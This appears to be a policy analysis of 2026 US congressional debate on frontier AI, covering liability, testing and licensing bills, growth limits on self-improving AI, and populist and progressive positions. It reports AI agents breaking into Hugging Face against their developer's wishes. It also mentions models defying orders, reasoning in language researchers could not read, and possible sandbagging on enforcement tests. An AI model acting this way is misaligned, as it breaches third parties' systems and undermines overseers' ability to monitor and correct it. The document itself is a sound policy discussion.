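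Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, described a more ordinary danger: an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered a human attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said AI has not yet produced new ways to attack such systems but is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". He wanted better information sharing and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. Because a human attacker was using the AI, the case is evidence of misuse, not of loss of control. But a utility that still uses its default passwords is equally exposed to a rogue agent.

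### Hawley's case for liability

Hawley wanted AI companies to be liable for damage their systems cause, a simpler remedy than any of the month's bills. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, asking why this standard doctrine of American law should not apply to them. He had written the day before that he would introduce a liability bill.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought that state rules on negligence and defective products, and laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, might already cover some cases, but that courts would take a long time to work out how they apply to AI agents. Criminal law is an even worse fit, because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Ohm asked senators to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.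 Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it was careful.

On September 29, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking California's computer-access law in the July attack. The group asked for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but not for damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

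Liability has an advantage over rules that apply when a company releases a model, because it would cover an accident during an internal test, which is where the July attack began. Officials would not have to know in advance which precautions work, since companies and their insurers would have to pay for accidents and would therefore have reason to find out.

But liability deters a company only to the extent that a court can award damages and collect them. The known harm to Hugging Face was limited, so compensating it would be a minor expense for OpenAI. Ohm's version might not have applied at all, because nobody was hurt and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. In the largest disasters, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and nobody could collect after the kind of catastrophe Coxon described. Hawley's principle would make companies more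 careful about accidents they can survive, but another measure is needed for the ones they can't. His support for mandatory testing suggests that he knows this.

### Whether China would slow down

The senators disagreed most about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and wanted to strengthen safeguards while development continued.

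Ernst was probably right that China would not copy an American pause out of goodwill. How much a pause would hurt the United States depends on how far ahead American companies are and how long they stop. Her point is also a weak objection to the measures the Senate was considering. Warner's bill would delay a release by about six weeks at most, and by less if the company used that time for its own tests. A duty to pay for damage would not stop any research.

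Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which had "severely restricted the internet and social media", would suddenly allow rogue agents "to go crazy" in an economy and society that it controls so tightly. This is a good argument about what Beijing wants, since agents that ignore orders would threaten the Communist Party too, but a weaker one about what will happen. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI did not want them to. A government can also censor what chatbots tell the public while its laboratories build stronger models as fast as they can.

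Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how soon AI systems would communicate in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. He said researchers could train other models to translate, but called that "a very brittle solution". If American researchers cannot reliably read a model's reasoning, Chinese censors probably can't either, even if they want to stay in control.

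Peters's dilemma would ease if the United States and China both agreed to limits. Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Gallego's point is more useful here than at the hearing, because a government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to negotiate.

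Ernst argued against a pause, but in Liu's account of the hearing, no senator called for halting the development of stronger AI or banning superintelligence. Sanders and Casar had released the text of their proposed ban a week earlier. The closest proposal was Kokotajlo's cut to research computing, which no senator is reported to have taken up.

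## November and December 2026: the election, calls for a pause and three frontier AI bills

AI was a newly prominent issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Sanders told CNN that AI had "become a major campaign issue all over the country", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But the law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties mostly talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

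Voters therefore gave the new majority no clear instruction about superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited, 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But people who want age checks on chatbots and people who want to ban superintelligence would both support guardrails.

### Four senators respond to a warning from inside the companies

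On November 24 Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies said recent breakthroughs had made staff doubt whether future frontier models could be sold safely. Researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some staff thought engineers could solve this problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

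These people know about models that nobody outside the companies has used, so their fears deserve more weight than most. But they were anonymous, and two dozen sources can't show how common the fear is among thousands of employees. Neither company dismissed the problem, and both indicated that they might slow some of their work.

Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that four senators had called for action. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, compared AI to nuclear weapons and wanted "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now". Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said "Congress must step up" but named no measure. Brian Schatz, who had wanted the Senate to take up AI in the weeks after the election, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until 2027. Sanders wanted Congress to "pause advanced AI development NOW".

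Only Sanders asked for a limit on development. Kelly's examiners would give the government much better information, but a company could keep training stronger models while the examiners monitored it. Sanders had not given up on a permanent ban, and Newsweek reported that he was urging colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. None of the other three joined him in calling for a pause or a ban.

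Schatz's impatience makes sense if the danger is as near as the companies' own staff believe. But waiting until January had a practical advantage, because Republicans still controlled both chambers in November, and eight weeks earlier Ted Cruz had blocked Warner's modest bill, which Schatz cosponsored.

### What Slotkin has proposed

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has asked for less than some coverage implies. A Newsweek subheading read "Slotkin Calls for AI Pause, Chip Ban", but the article quotes her asking for neither. It quotes her telling *Time* that the country had experience of taking a dangerous new technology, nuclear power, and "putting left and right limits around it". Either a pause or a safety test would be such a limit.

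Her one specific proposal in the article is a bipartisan joint committee on AI safety, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee had nine senators and nine representatives and, unlike most joint committees, could send bills to the floor. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, had a legal duty to keep the committee informed.

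A similar committee would help because responsibility for AI is split among several committees. In 2026 the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee, two House committees shared responsibility for the leading House bill, and Hawley had to hold his hearing on rogue AI in an unrelated subcommittee. A single committee could build expertise and hire staff with security clearances.

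The comparison has two weaknesses. In 1946 the government owned the technology, so the committee could learn nearly everything by questioning one agency. Private companies own frontier AI, and a new committee would know little about their unreleased models unless a law forced the companies to disclose more. The old committee also came to promote the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977 after years of complaints that it was too close to the people it oversaw. A committee on AI would hear from the same handful of companies every week and could easily become too close to them.

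### One licensing bill and two others

Members of Congress put forward two strict new bills in early December. On December 2, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, called it the boldest and most comprehensive legislation on the subject to date. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed a day later in the Senate with the MONITOR Act. By then Lori Trahan had revised a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte had introduced in July.

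Under any of the three bills, the government could keep a dangerous model off the market, but only Schiff's would create licensing in the strict sense, where a company may not release a model until the government approves it. Hashim and colleagues compared the bills on December 4 and described them as follows.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
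| When | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it | Before release | Not reported |
| What a model needs | It must meet safety standards that the government sets | Government approval | Evaluation, with no binding federal standards |
| Who can block it | The Commerce Secretary | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government; in the July version, the Commerce Secretary |
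| Internal use | Yes | Not reported | Yes in the July version, through emergency orders |
| Liability | Developers pay for unintended actions that harm third parties | Not reported | Not reported |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start | Emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats, one Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |
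| Licensing? | No, though close in practice | Yes | No |

The SAFE draft works more like the rules for cars than the rules for medicines. A carmaker has to meet federal safety standards but doesn't wait for approval, and the government can step in if a car turns out to be dangerous. The draft would be closer to the rules for medicines if government evaluators had to finish their tests before a company could use a new AI model, even internally. If the evaluators were overworked, the company would then have to wait much as it would for a licence.

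FRONTIER is the mildest of the three. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the July version, H.R. 9925, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The bill would also have required evaluations. Without binding standards, the evaluators would presumably judge a developer against its own safety plan, and a company with an undemanding plan could pass.

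Hashim and colleagues believe MONITOR would write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. The administration's June order disclaimed licensing, but within days the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. A statute would at least set out the requirements companies had to meet and put the decision on the record. It would also leave every new model dependent on officials who answer to the president, which is a reason for caution whichever party holds the office.

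### Who should do the testing

Schiff had argued for outside supervision on September 13 in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He wrote that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind for years" and that developers had begun to "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents". He thought one of the most promising suggestions was to put "truly independent monitors" inside the companies, which is much the same idea as Kelly's examiners.

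Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, private organisations would do this work. They can pay enough to hire good researchers and can start sooner than a new government office that has to recruit its staff. But they could come to depend on the companies for business. Trahan and Obernolte evidently saw this risk in July, because their bill required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. A yearly report would reveal this dependence only after it had developed.

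Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for business, and evaluators who work inside a company all year would see far more than METR could in its six days at OpenAI. But government examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. Evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers may adopt their assumptions, and some will hope for a job there.

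The SAFE draft's clearest advantage is that it covers models a company never sells. A rule that applies only at release, like Warner's 45-day rule, would not have covered most of the July attack. According to Axios, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If Congress regulated only releases, companies would have another reason to keep their most dangerous systems in-house, where those systems could still escape or help train stronger ones.

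The draft's liability rule also closely fits the July attack, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, a third party. Paul Ohm's narrower proposal might not have covered the attack. Hugging Face could recover its losses under the SAFE rule as Hashim and colleagues describe it. Like Hawley's plan, though, the rule would be little use after a disaster that bankrupted the company responsible.

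Safety groups had set out their minimum demands before any of the three bills existed. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluation before both internal and external use, and freedom for states to go further (ARI 2026). SAFE meets all three demands. FRONTIER does not meet the demand for binding standards, and how many MONITOR meets depends on how it treats internal use.

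### The retreat from overriding state laws

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Six months earlier, however, Trahan had accepted a three-year override of state laws on AI development. It was in the 269-page draft that she and Obernolte released in June with two more members from each party, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the idea had already brought her significant criticism. They turned the draft's part about frontier models into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, described as fast for Congress on any subject.

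Hashim and colleagues called the change "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Democrats have certainly shifted in what they will sign, but there is weaker evidence of a shift among Republicans, since only one of them supports any of the three bills and Cruz still wanted federal rules to displace at least some state ones. Obernolte, the first-named sponsor of the July bill, has not formally signed on to Trahan's new version, although she says they are still talking. The bill may have lost its bipartisan sponsorship because it dropped the override.

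Maloy shows how a Republican can support the change. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, she said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The same states' rights argument helped defeat the ten-year moratorium in 2025. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" and said it would include civil penalties for violations and emergency authority for serious and immediate danger.

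### Limits on growth, and on AI that does AI research

The most unusual part of the SAFE draft would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies commit to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues called SAFE the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly.

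A limit on capabilities needs a way to measure them. CAISI might use AI agents' time horizon, the length of task they can complete, which had been doubling about every seven months. The time an agent needs to reach a longer horizon is:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the best agent can handle an eight-hour task and the target is a working month, or about 167 hours. Reaching it would take about 4.4 doublings, or 31 months at the old pace. If CAISI allowed no more than one doubling a year, it would take 53 months, giving safety researchers and regulators almost two more years.

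Limits on what a model can do are hard to enforce because a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it. A company might break the limit by accident, and CAISI would then have to decide whether to make it lock the model away. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests used to enforce the limit, or avoid looking for its best performance. Limits on inputs are easier to enforce, because engineers can count chips and operations in advance. But they become less effective as companies learn to get more out of the same chips, and AI systems that do research are likely to speed this up. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit.

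A smaller proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The bill would not limit that development, but a regulator could hardly enforce a limit without the information CAISI would collect.

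CAISI's power to require human oversight could go further than the growth limits. If CAISI required people to choose the experiments and approve each training run, fully automated AI research, which no person directs, would be unlawful. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban such research, and the wording they quote seems to support this.

But the draft would permit such a ban without requiring one. An administration that wanted AI to advance quickly could set the required level of oversight very low. Even a strict rule might achieve little if people no longer understood what they were approving. Kokotajlo had warned the Senate about a human board that relied on AI systems to explain their own work, and such a board could sign every form without that understanding. CAISI would decide whether this counted as "meaningful" oversight, and judges would decide after the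 first lawsuit.

The companies would have a decent argument in court. The Supreme Court has held since 2022 that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic importance. The words about growth limits are fairly clear, but the words about oversight only imply a ban on automated research, so the sponsors would do well to state the ban outright if they intend one.

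A ban on automated research would also be much narrower than the Sanders–Casar ban. People could still build superintelligence with AI's help, as long as they stayed in charge of the work. CAISI could relax the rule without a vote in Congress, which would be useful if researchers learned to control more capable systems but dangerous if an impatient government took office.

### Amodei's speed limit

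On November 30, Dario Amodei proposed a simpler rule that would legally require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days and delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait would hardly matter today if companies need many months to produce each new model. It would matter a great deal if AI systems began to produce their own successors within weeks, because it caps the number of rounds of self-improvement in a year:

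maximum rounds per year = 365 ÷ days of waiting

A 90-day wait allows about four rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. An inspector can check a date far more easily than a growth rate. But the rule does not limit the size of each round, and a company could keep using its older models during the wait. Fourteen days would restrain only an extremely fast process. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news, so investors apparently did not expect the wait to cost the company much.

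Amodei has an obvious interest in rules his company can work under, but he has accepted the central premise of the SAFE draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He said on X that he would be open to a full pause if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China, though he thought this unlikely. Otherwise, he wanted democracies to regulate the pace of AI development at home while slowing China through chip controls and better laboratory security.

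Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart executive, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the federal government had any legal mechanism to mandate a slowdown. She expected more targeted rules, such as product liability and export controls. Her doubt is reasonable under current law, but Congress can create a mechanism, and the SAFE draft is an attempt to do so.

### Eighteen months

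Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress enacted it in July 2027, which would be quick, the limits on growth and the rules on human oversight would begin in January 2029. Kokotajlo gave Anthropic and OpenAI about a 50% chance of automating their whole research process before then. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, agents' time horizon would grow about sixfold during the 18 months. A new president would take office that month, and nobody yet knows how strictly that person would apply the rules.

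Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would have to write standards for a technology that has none, hear objections and hire evaluators whom the companies also want to hire. Rushed rules might be struck down in court or require the wrong tests.

The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost from the start, which would cover part of the gap. This power would work best against a particular model that had already done something alarming. It would be badly suited to recursive self-improvement, where each new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last. The Secretary would also have to learn of the danger without evaluators inside the companies, who would start only when the rest of the rules took effect.

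As drafted, the legal power that might stop automated AI research could take effect after companies had already automated it. This is a serious flaw in the strongest of the three bills, but it is easy to fix while the text is still a draft. The sponsors could make parts of the bill take effect sooner. Companies can report incidents without waiting for a testing standard, and they already know how much computing power they use for AI research. A temporary limit on that use, or Amodei's waiting period, could begin within weeks and last until CAISI was ready. Beyer said in November that he and his colleagues were still seeking advice on the bill.

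### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Beyer is also a founder of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act. A caucus is an informal group of members with no power over bills, but it can brief members, recruit cosponsors and give a Republican allies on an issue that the president has called a hoax. Newsweek reported that this one would be the first in Congress to focus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Its founders also want to preserve American competitiveness.

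Whitesides complained that people in Washington often talk as if Congress must either outlaw AI or leave it alone. He called this "a false choice" and asked for "smart, targeted solutions". He is right that there are many options between the two, and most of the 2026 bills are among them. But hardly anyone in Congress holds the position he was arguing against. Even the Sanders–Casar bill would leave most AI now in use alone.

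The underlying disagreement is about whether anyone can make superintelligence controllable. Whitesides said that "safe, secure, and controllable AI is the only path to unlocking its full promise". Sanders could agree with that statement, but he would add that no one yet knows how to build a controllable superintelligence and that companies should not try until they do. The caucus has not taken a position on what should happen if the targeted solutions fail.

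Its founders may disagree about how far to go. Beyer's draft would let officials limit how fast AI improves. Moran argued in an essay for Transformer that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. He is not a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act.

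## Populist Republicans and progressives: shared fears and different remedies

Populist politicians describe politics as a contest between ordinary people and a powerful elite. In 2025 and 2026, several Republicans and the progressives around Bernie Sanders agreed that on AI, the elite was the owners of the large technology companies. Both groups warned about lost jobs and concentrated power and talked a lot about control. This could mean billionaires' control over everyone else or people's control over machines, and the populist Republicans mostly meant the first.

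### Hawley and the "common man"

Josh Hawley made the fullest populist case on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a few weeks before he introduced his testing bill. He attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. He opened with Gilgamesh, a king in Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent, and compared Silicon Valley's "tech barons" to him.

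Hawley's main example was Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist who promoted transhumanism in the 1950s. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley thought the words "a few of us" revealed the movement's elitism. He reasoned that people who want to escape ordinary human limits will look down on those who live within them, especially farmers and builders who earn their living by physical labour, and that AI would let this elite do without everyone else. He argued that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the "common man" and so could not coexist with transhumanism.

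Hawley's claim about motives is the weakest part of his argument. Many people build AI without hoping to live forever, and Hawley said AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If the boosters' beliefs make no difference, his case depends on AI's effect on the economy. On that point, he cited the country's 3.5 million truckers and one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level office jobs could be gone in five years. He also said self-driving vehicles would put drivers out of work "near instantly", which is unlikely, because companies would have to buy the vehicles and states would have to allow them.

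WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reported that many speakers at the conference besides Hawley denounced transhumanism. The American Conservative remarked dryly that the subject would not be the centrepiece of so many speeches if it were boring.

Hawley mentioned superintelligence once, in passing, as a stage on the way to people living "infinitely in the cloud". He feared that tech barons would control AI and use it to rule. Loss of control is nearly the opposite problem, because not even the barons could direct the system. A law that weakened the barons might do nothing about an AI system that had escaped their control. One of Hawley's requests, government inspection of all frontier systems, would help with both problems.

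His emphasis shifted several times over the next year. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), he said that talking to parents and seeing their children's conversations with chatbots had convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act. He urged Republicans to see the political gain in opposing higher electricity bills, and he objected to chatbots that challenged people's religious beliefs. When he raised AI with Trump, he said, they talked about electricity bills and child safety. Compact's *We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*, an interview from February, traced his views to a Christian understanding of individual dignity, work and the family.

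In June Hawley told a gala held by American Compass, a conservative think tank, that AI left to itself would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He said Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or the party of the worker, the family and the small town (*Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026). Five days later he published an article about jobs, data centres and safety. *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026) opens with a council meeting that filled a school gymnasium in Festus, Missouri, although its title sounds like a warning about loss of control.

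The clearest change was in Hawley's argument for his testing bill. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he demanded a vote on the bill, citing rogue agents, and held a hearing about them. A year earlier, he had promoted it by talking about civil liberties and jobs.

Hawley had returned to the issue of electricity by November 11, when he became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centres, as Merino (2026) reported in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*. He listed it among the things Senate Republicans should do in their last six weeks in the majority, alongside defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. His spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress guaranteed that taxpayers would see "no rate increases", a condition Congress could meet without passing any rules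 on AI safety.

### Greene, Massie and Moran

Marjorie Taylor Greene, who left the House in January 2026, turned against the ten-year ban on state AI laws in a June 3, 2025 post, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Greene slams AI regulation ban in 'spending bill'*. Her worry about AI's unknown future abilities could include loss of control, but the harms she described in detail were economic. She said AI could replace many of the manufacturing jobs in her district, where unemployment was 2.8%, and leave it with one of the highest unemployment rates in the country. She also predicted that the government would seize private land to connect "the future Skynet", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*.

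Two days after her post, Greene chaired a House Oversight hearing and said she supported AI "in many different faculties", MeriTalk reported. But she openly broke with Trump later that summer when he signed orders to speed up AI development. She wrote that competing with China did not mean becoming like China by threatening states' rights and replacing jobs on a mass scale. She also worried about water supplies that cross state lines, according to The Independent.

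Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will regulate AI at all. In late 2026 Dario Amodei predicted an intense few months for AI legislation and said he would argue for strong guardrails. Massie replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and set up political action committees to fund politicians. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, in a post that Newsweek quoted. He said he was concerned about harm to consumers and did not mention loss of control.

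In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state laws, even though much of the industry had lobbied for it. This is some evidence against Massie's diagnosis. But refusing an industry a favour is easier than regulating it, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier AI. Massie's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. He wants a president and cabinet secretaries who will break the "doom loop", but presidential candidates raise money from the same donors.

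Other Republicans have taken up local objections to data centres. Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July 2026 that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums on them because people in his state were "on fire", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Eli Crane asked at the April roundtable whether humanity was "engineering our own destruction". He is the only populist Republican besides Hawley who has plainly raised a danger on that scale, and he has not proposed a remedy.

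Nathaniel Moran has done more about loss of control than any of them, though "populist" doesn't fit him. He asked about self-improving AI in June 2025 and followed a year later with bills on incident reporting and a shutdown power. Yet he has urged Congress to get out of innovators' way and wants safeguards that let America move fast. He treats a runaway AI system as a technical and security problem that responsible companies and officials can manage together, whereas Hawley and Massie think the companies are the problem.

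### The progressive case

Sanders also begins with corporate power, and most of what he said at a conference in September 2026 overlaps with Hawley's views. He complained that the public had almost no say in the AI revolution, even though the country was supposedly a democracy, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una "Asamblea Pro-Humanos"* (2026). He also warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work.

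But Sanders has added loss of control to these worries. In an interview that ABC News carried, he asked whether "we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control. He told reporters on a call that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Roll Call reported that he compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and that he also feared for democratic institutions and the financial system. As his fear grew, he went from wanting to stop data centres in December 2025 to wanting to ban superintelligence by September 2026.

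Progressives link extinction to corporate power because they expect companies to risk everyone's lives for money. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, gave this view some support when he wrote that developers keep working on technology they believe could cause human extinction because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise develop it, Common Dreams reported. The concern about rivals complicates the progressive argument, because a government laboratory with no shareholders could face the same pressure from China and lose control of a system just as easily. Removing the profit motive would therefore remove only part of the danger.

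Greg Casar has focused on loss of control more than any other progressive. In early September he spoke of companies admitting that their models had "escaped human control or defied human orders". He then described superintelligence as AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off", according to Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pursue International Agreements*. His own bill instead defines it by whether a system outperforms people or could disempower them. His spoken definition would allow a machine smarter than every scientist if it had a reliable off switch. A law using that definition would be easier to defend, but the government would have to be sure the switch worked.

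Casar's model for a worldwide ban was the Cold War effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort supports his case because it showed that bitter rivals can agree on limits and inspect for violations. But the comparison is flawed because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would exempt no country. The two countries in the lead would give up the most.

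Ocasio-Cortez has mostly talked about surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills, and she emphasized human survival less in June 2026 than in March, so her record is much closer to Hawley's than to Casar's. Elizabeth Warren moved the other way. She questioned witnesses about chip sales and economic risks in June 2026, then backed a pause on advanced AI on September 16, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.

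Ro Khanna's position hardly changed between June 2025, when he asked about mandatory outside checks, and September 2026, when he called for inspections and standards agreed with China. He did not name the risks he had in mind. Inspectors could learn what laboratories in both countries were building, and the laboratories would have to meet safety standards, but one that met them could still build superintelligence. Khanna's agreement would make the AI race safer, while Sanders wants Trump and Xi to end it. Khanna's more modest agreement would also be easier to reach, because neither leader would have to give up what Trump says the winner will gain.

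### What each side would do

| Remedy | Populist Republicans | Progressives |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Hawley wants companies to pay for damage their systems cause | Sanders and Casar want prison terms and the "corporate death penalty" for breaking their ban |
| Testing | Hawley would make it compulsory | Khanna wants outside checks; Sanders and Casar would also require approval |
| State authority | Hawley and Greene fought to preserve it | Sanders voted to preserve it |
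| Public ownership | No known proposal | Sanders would set up a public fund by taxing AI companies' stock |
| New department | No known proposal | Sanders and Casar would create one |
| Halting data centres | Hawley, since November 2026 | Sanders, since December 2025; Ocasio-Cortez, since March 2026 |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Nobody | Sanders and Casar |

Hawley prefers to give power to individuals and juries. In his 2025 speech, he wanted Americans to have property rights in their data and Congress to repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. "Open the courtroom doors," he said. Sanders and Casar would rely on officials who could stop a project before it hurt anyone. Their approach has an advantage for loss of control, because a jury hears a case only after the damage is done. But it depends on a president appointing people who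 want to do the job.

Hawley is willing to ban some uses of AI. He said in the same speech that only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents. Those rules would outlaw products that companies already sell, whereas the performance test in the Sanders–Casar ban might not. But a company could obey all of Hawley's rules and still build a superintelligence, which could be dangerous even if it were barred from these uses. Hawley would ban the uses that take people's jobs, which makes sense if he is trying to protect work and dignity.

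Public ownership is the remedy Republicans are least likely to support. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to create a public investment fund (a sovereign wealth fund), financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund would address the complaint that a few owners will take all the gains, but it is in tension with his ban. If the fund kept shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, the public would lose money whenever the government stopped those companies from building something profitable, so future politicians would have a new reason not to stop them.

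### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, appeared one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute organised and several hundred people attended. Bannon has never served in Congress, but his large following among Trump's supporters makes it somewhat safer politically for Republican members to disagree with the president about AI. The listed speakers also included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders, and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

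The institute had prepared for this in March by setting out 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must be accountable for it. Its draft preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists "childhood and family, faith, and community" alongside civil liberties, privacy and democratic governance. Conservatives and socialists can both sign it without giving anything up. Broad coalitions usually start with such agreements, which is why they tend to struggle when someone drafts a bill.

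Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. He asked AI executives to stop funding campaign groups that opposed candidates who wanted guardrails, a complaint very similar to Massie's. Bannon, who spoke next, said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Casar was more hopeful than most people in Washington and thought Congress was "closer than ever to breaking the dam" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

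Sanders and Bannon disagreed over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying China chips and all other American technology, before turning to regulation at home. Their positions are somewhat closer than they sounded, because Sanders's data centre bill would also block chip exports to China, at least until China passed similar laws. But Sanders would use the chips as leverage, while Bannon gave no sign that anything China did would persuade him to allow their sale.

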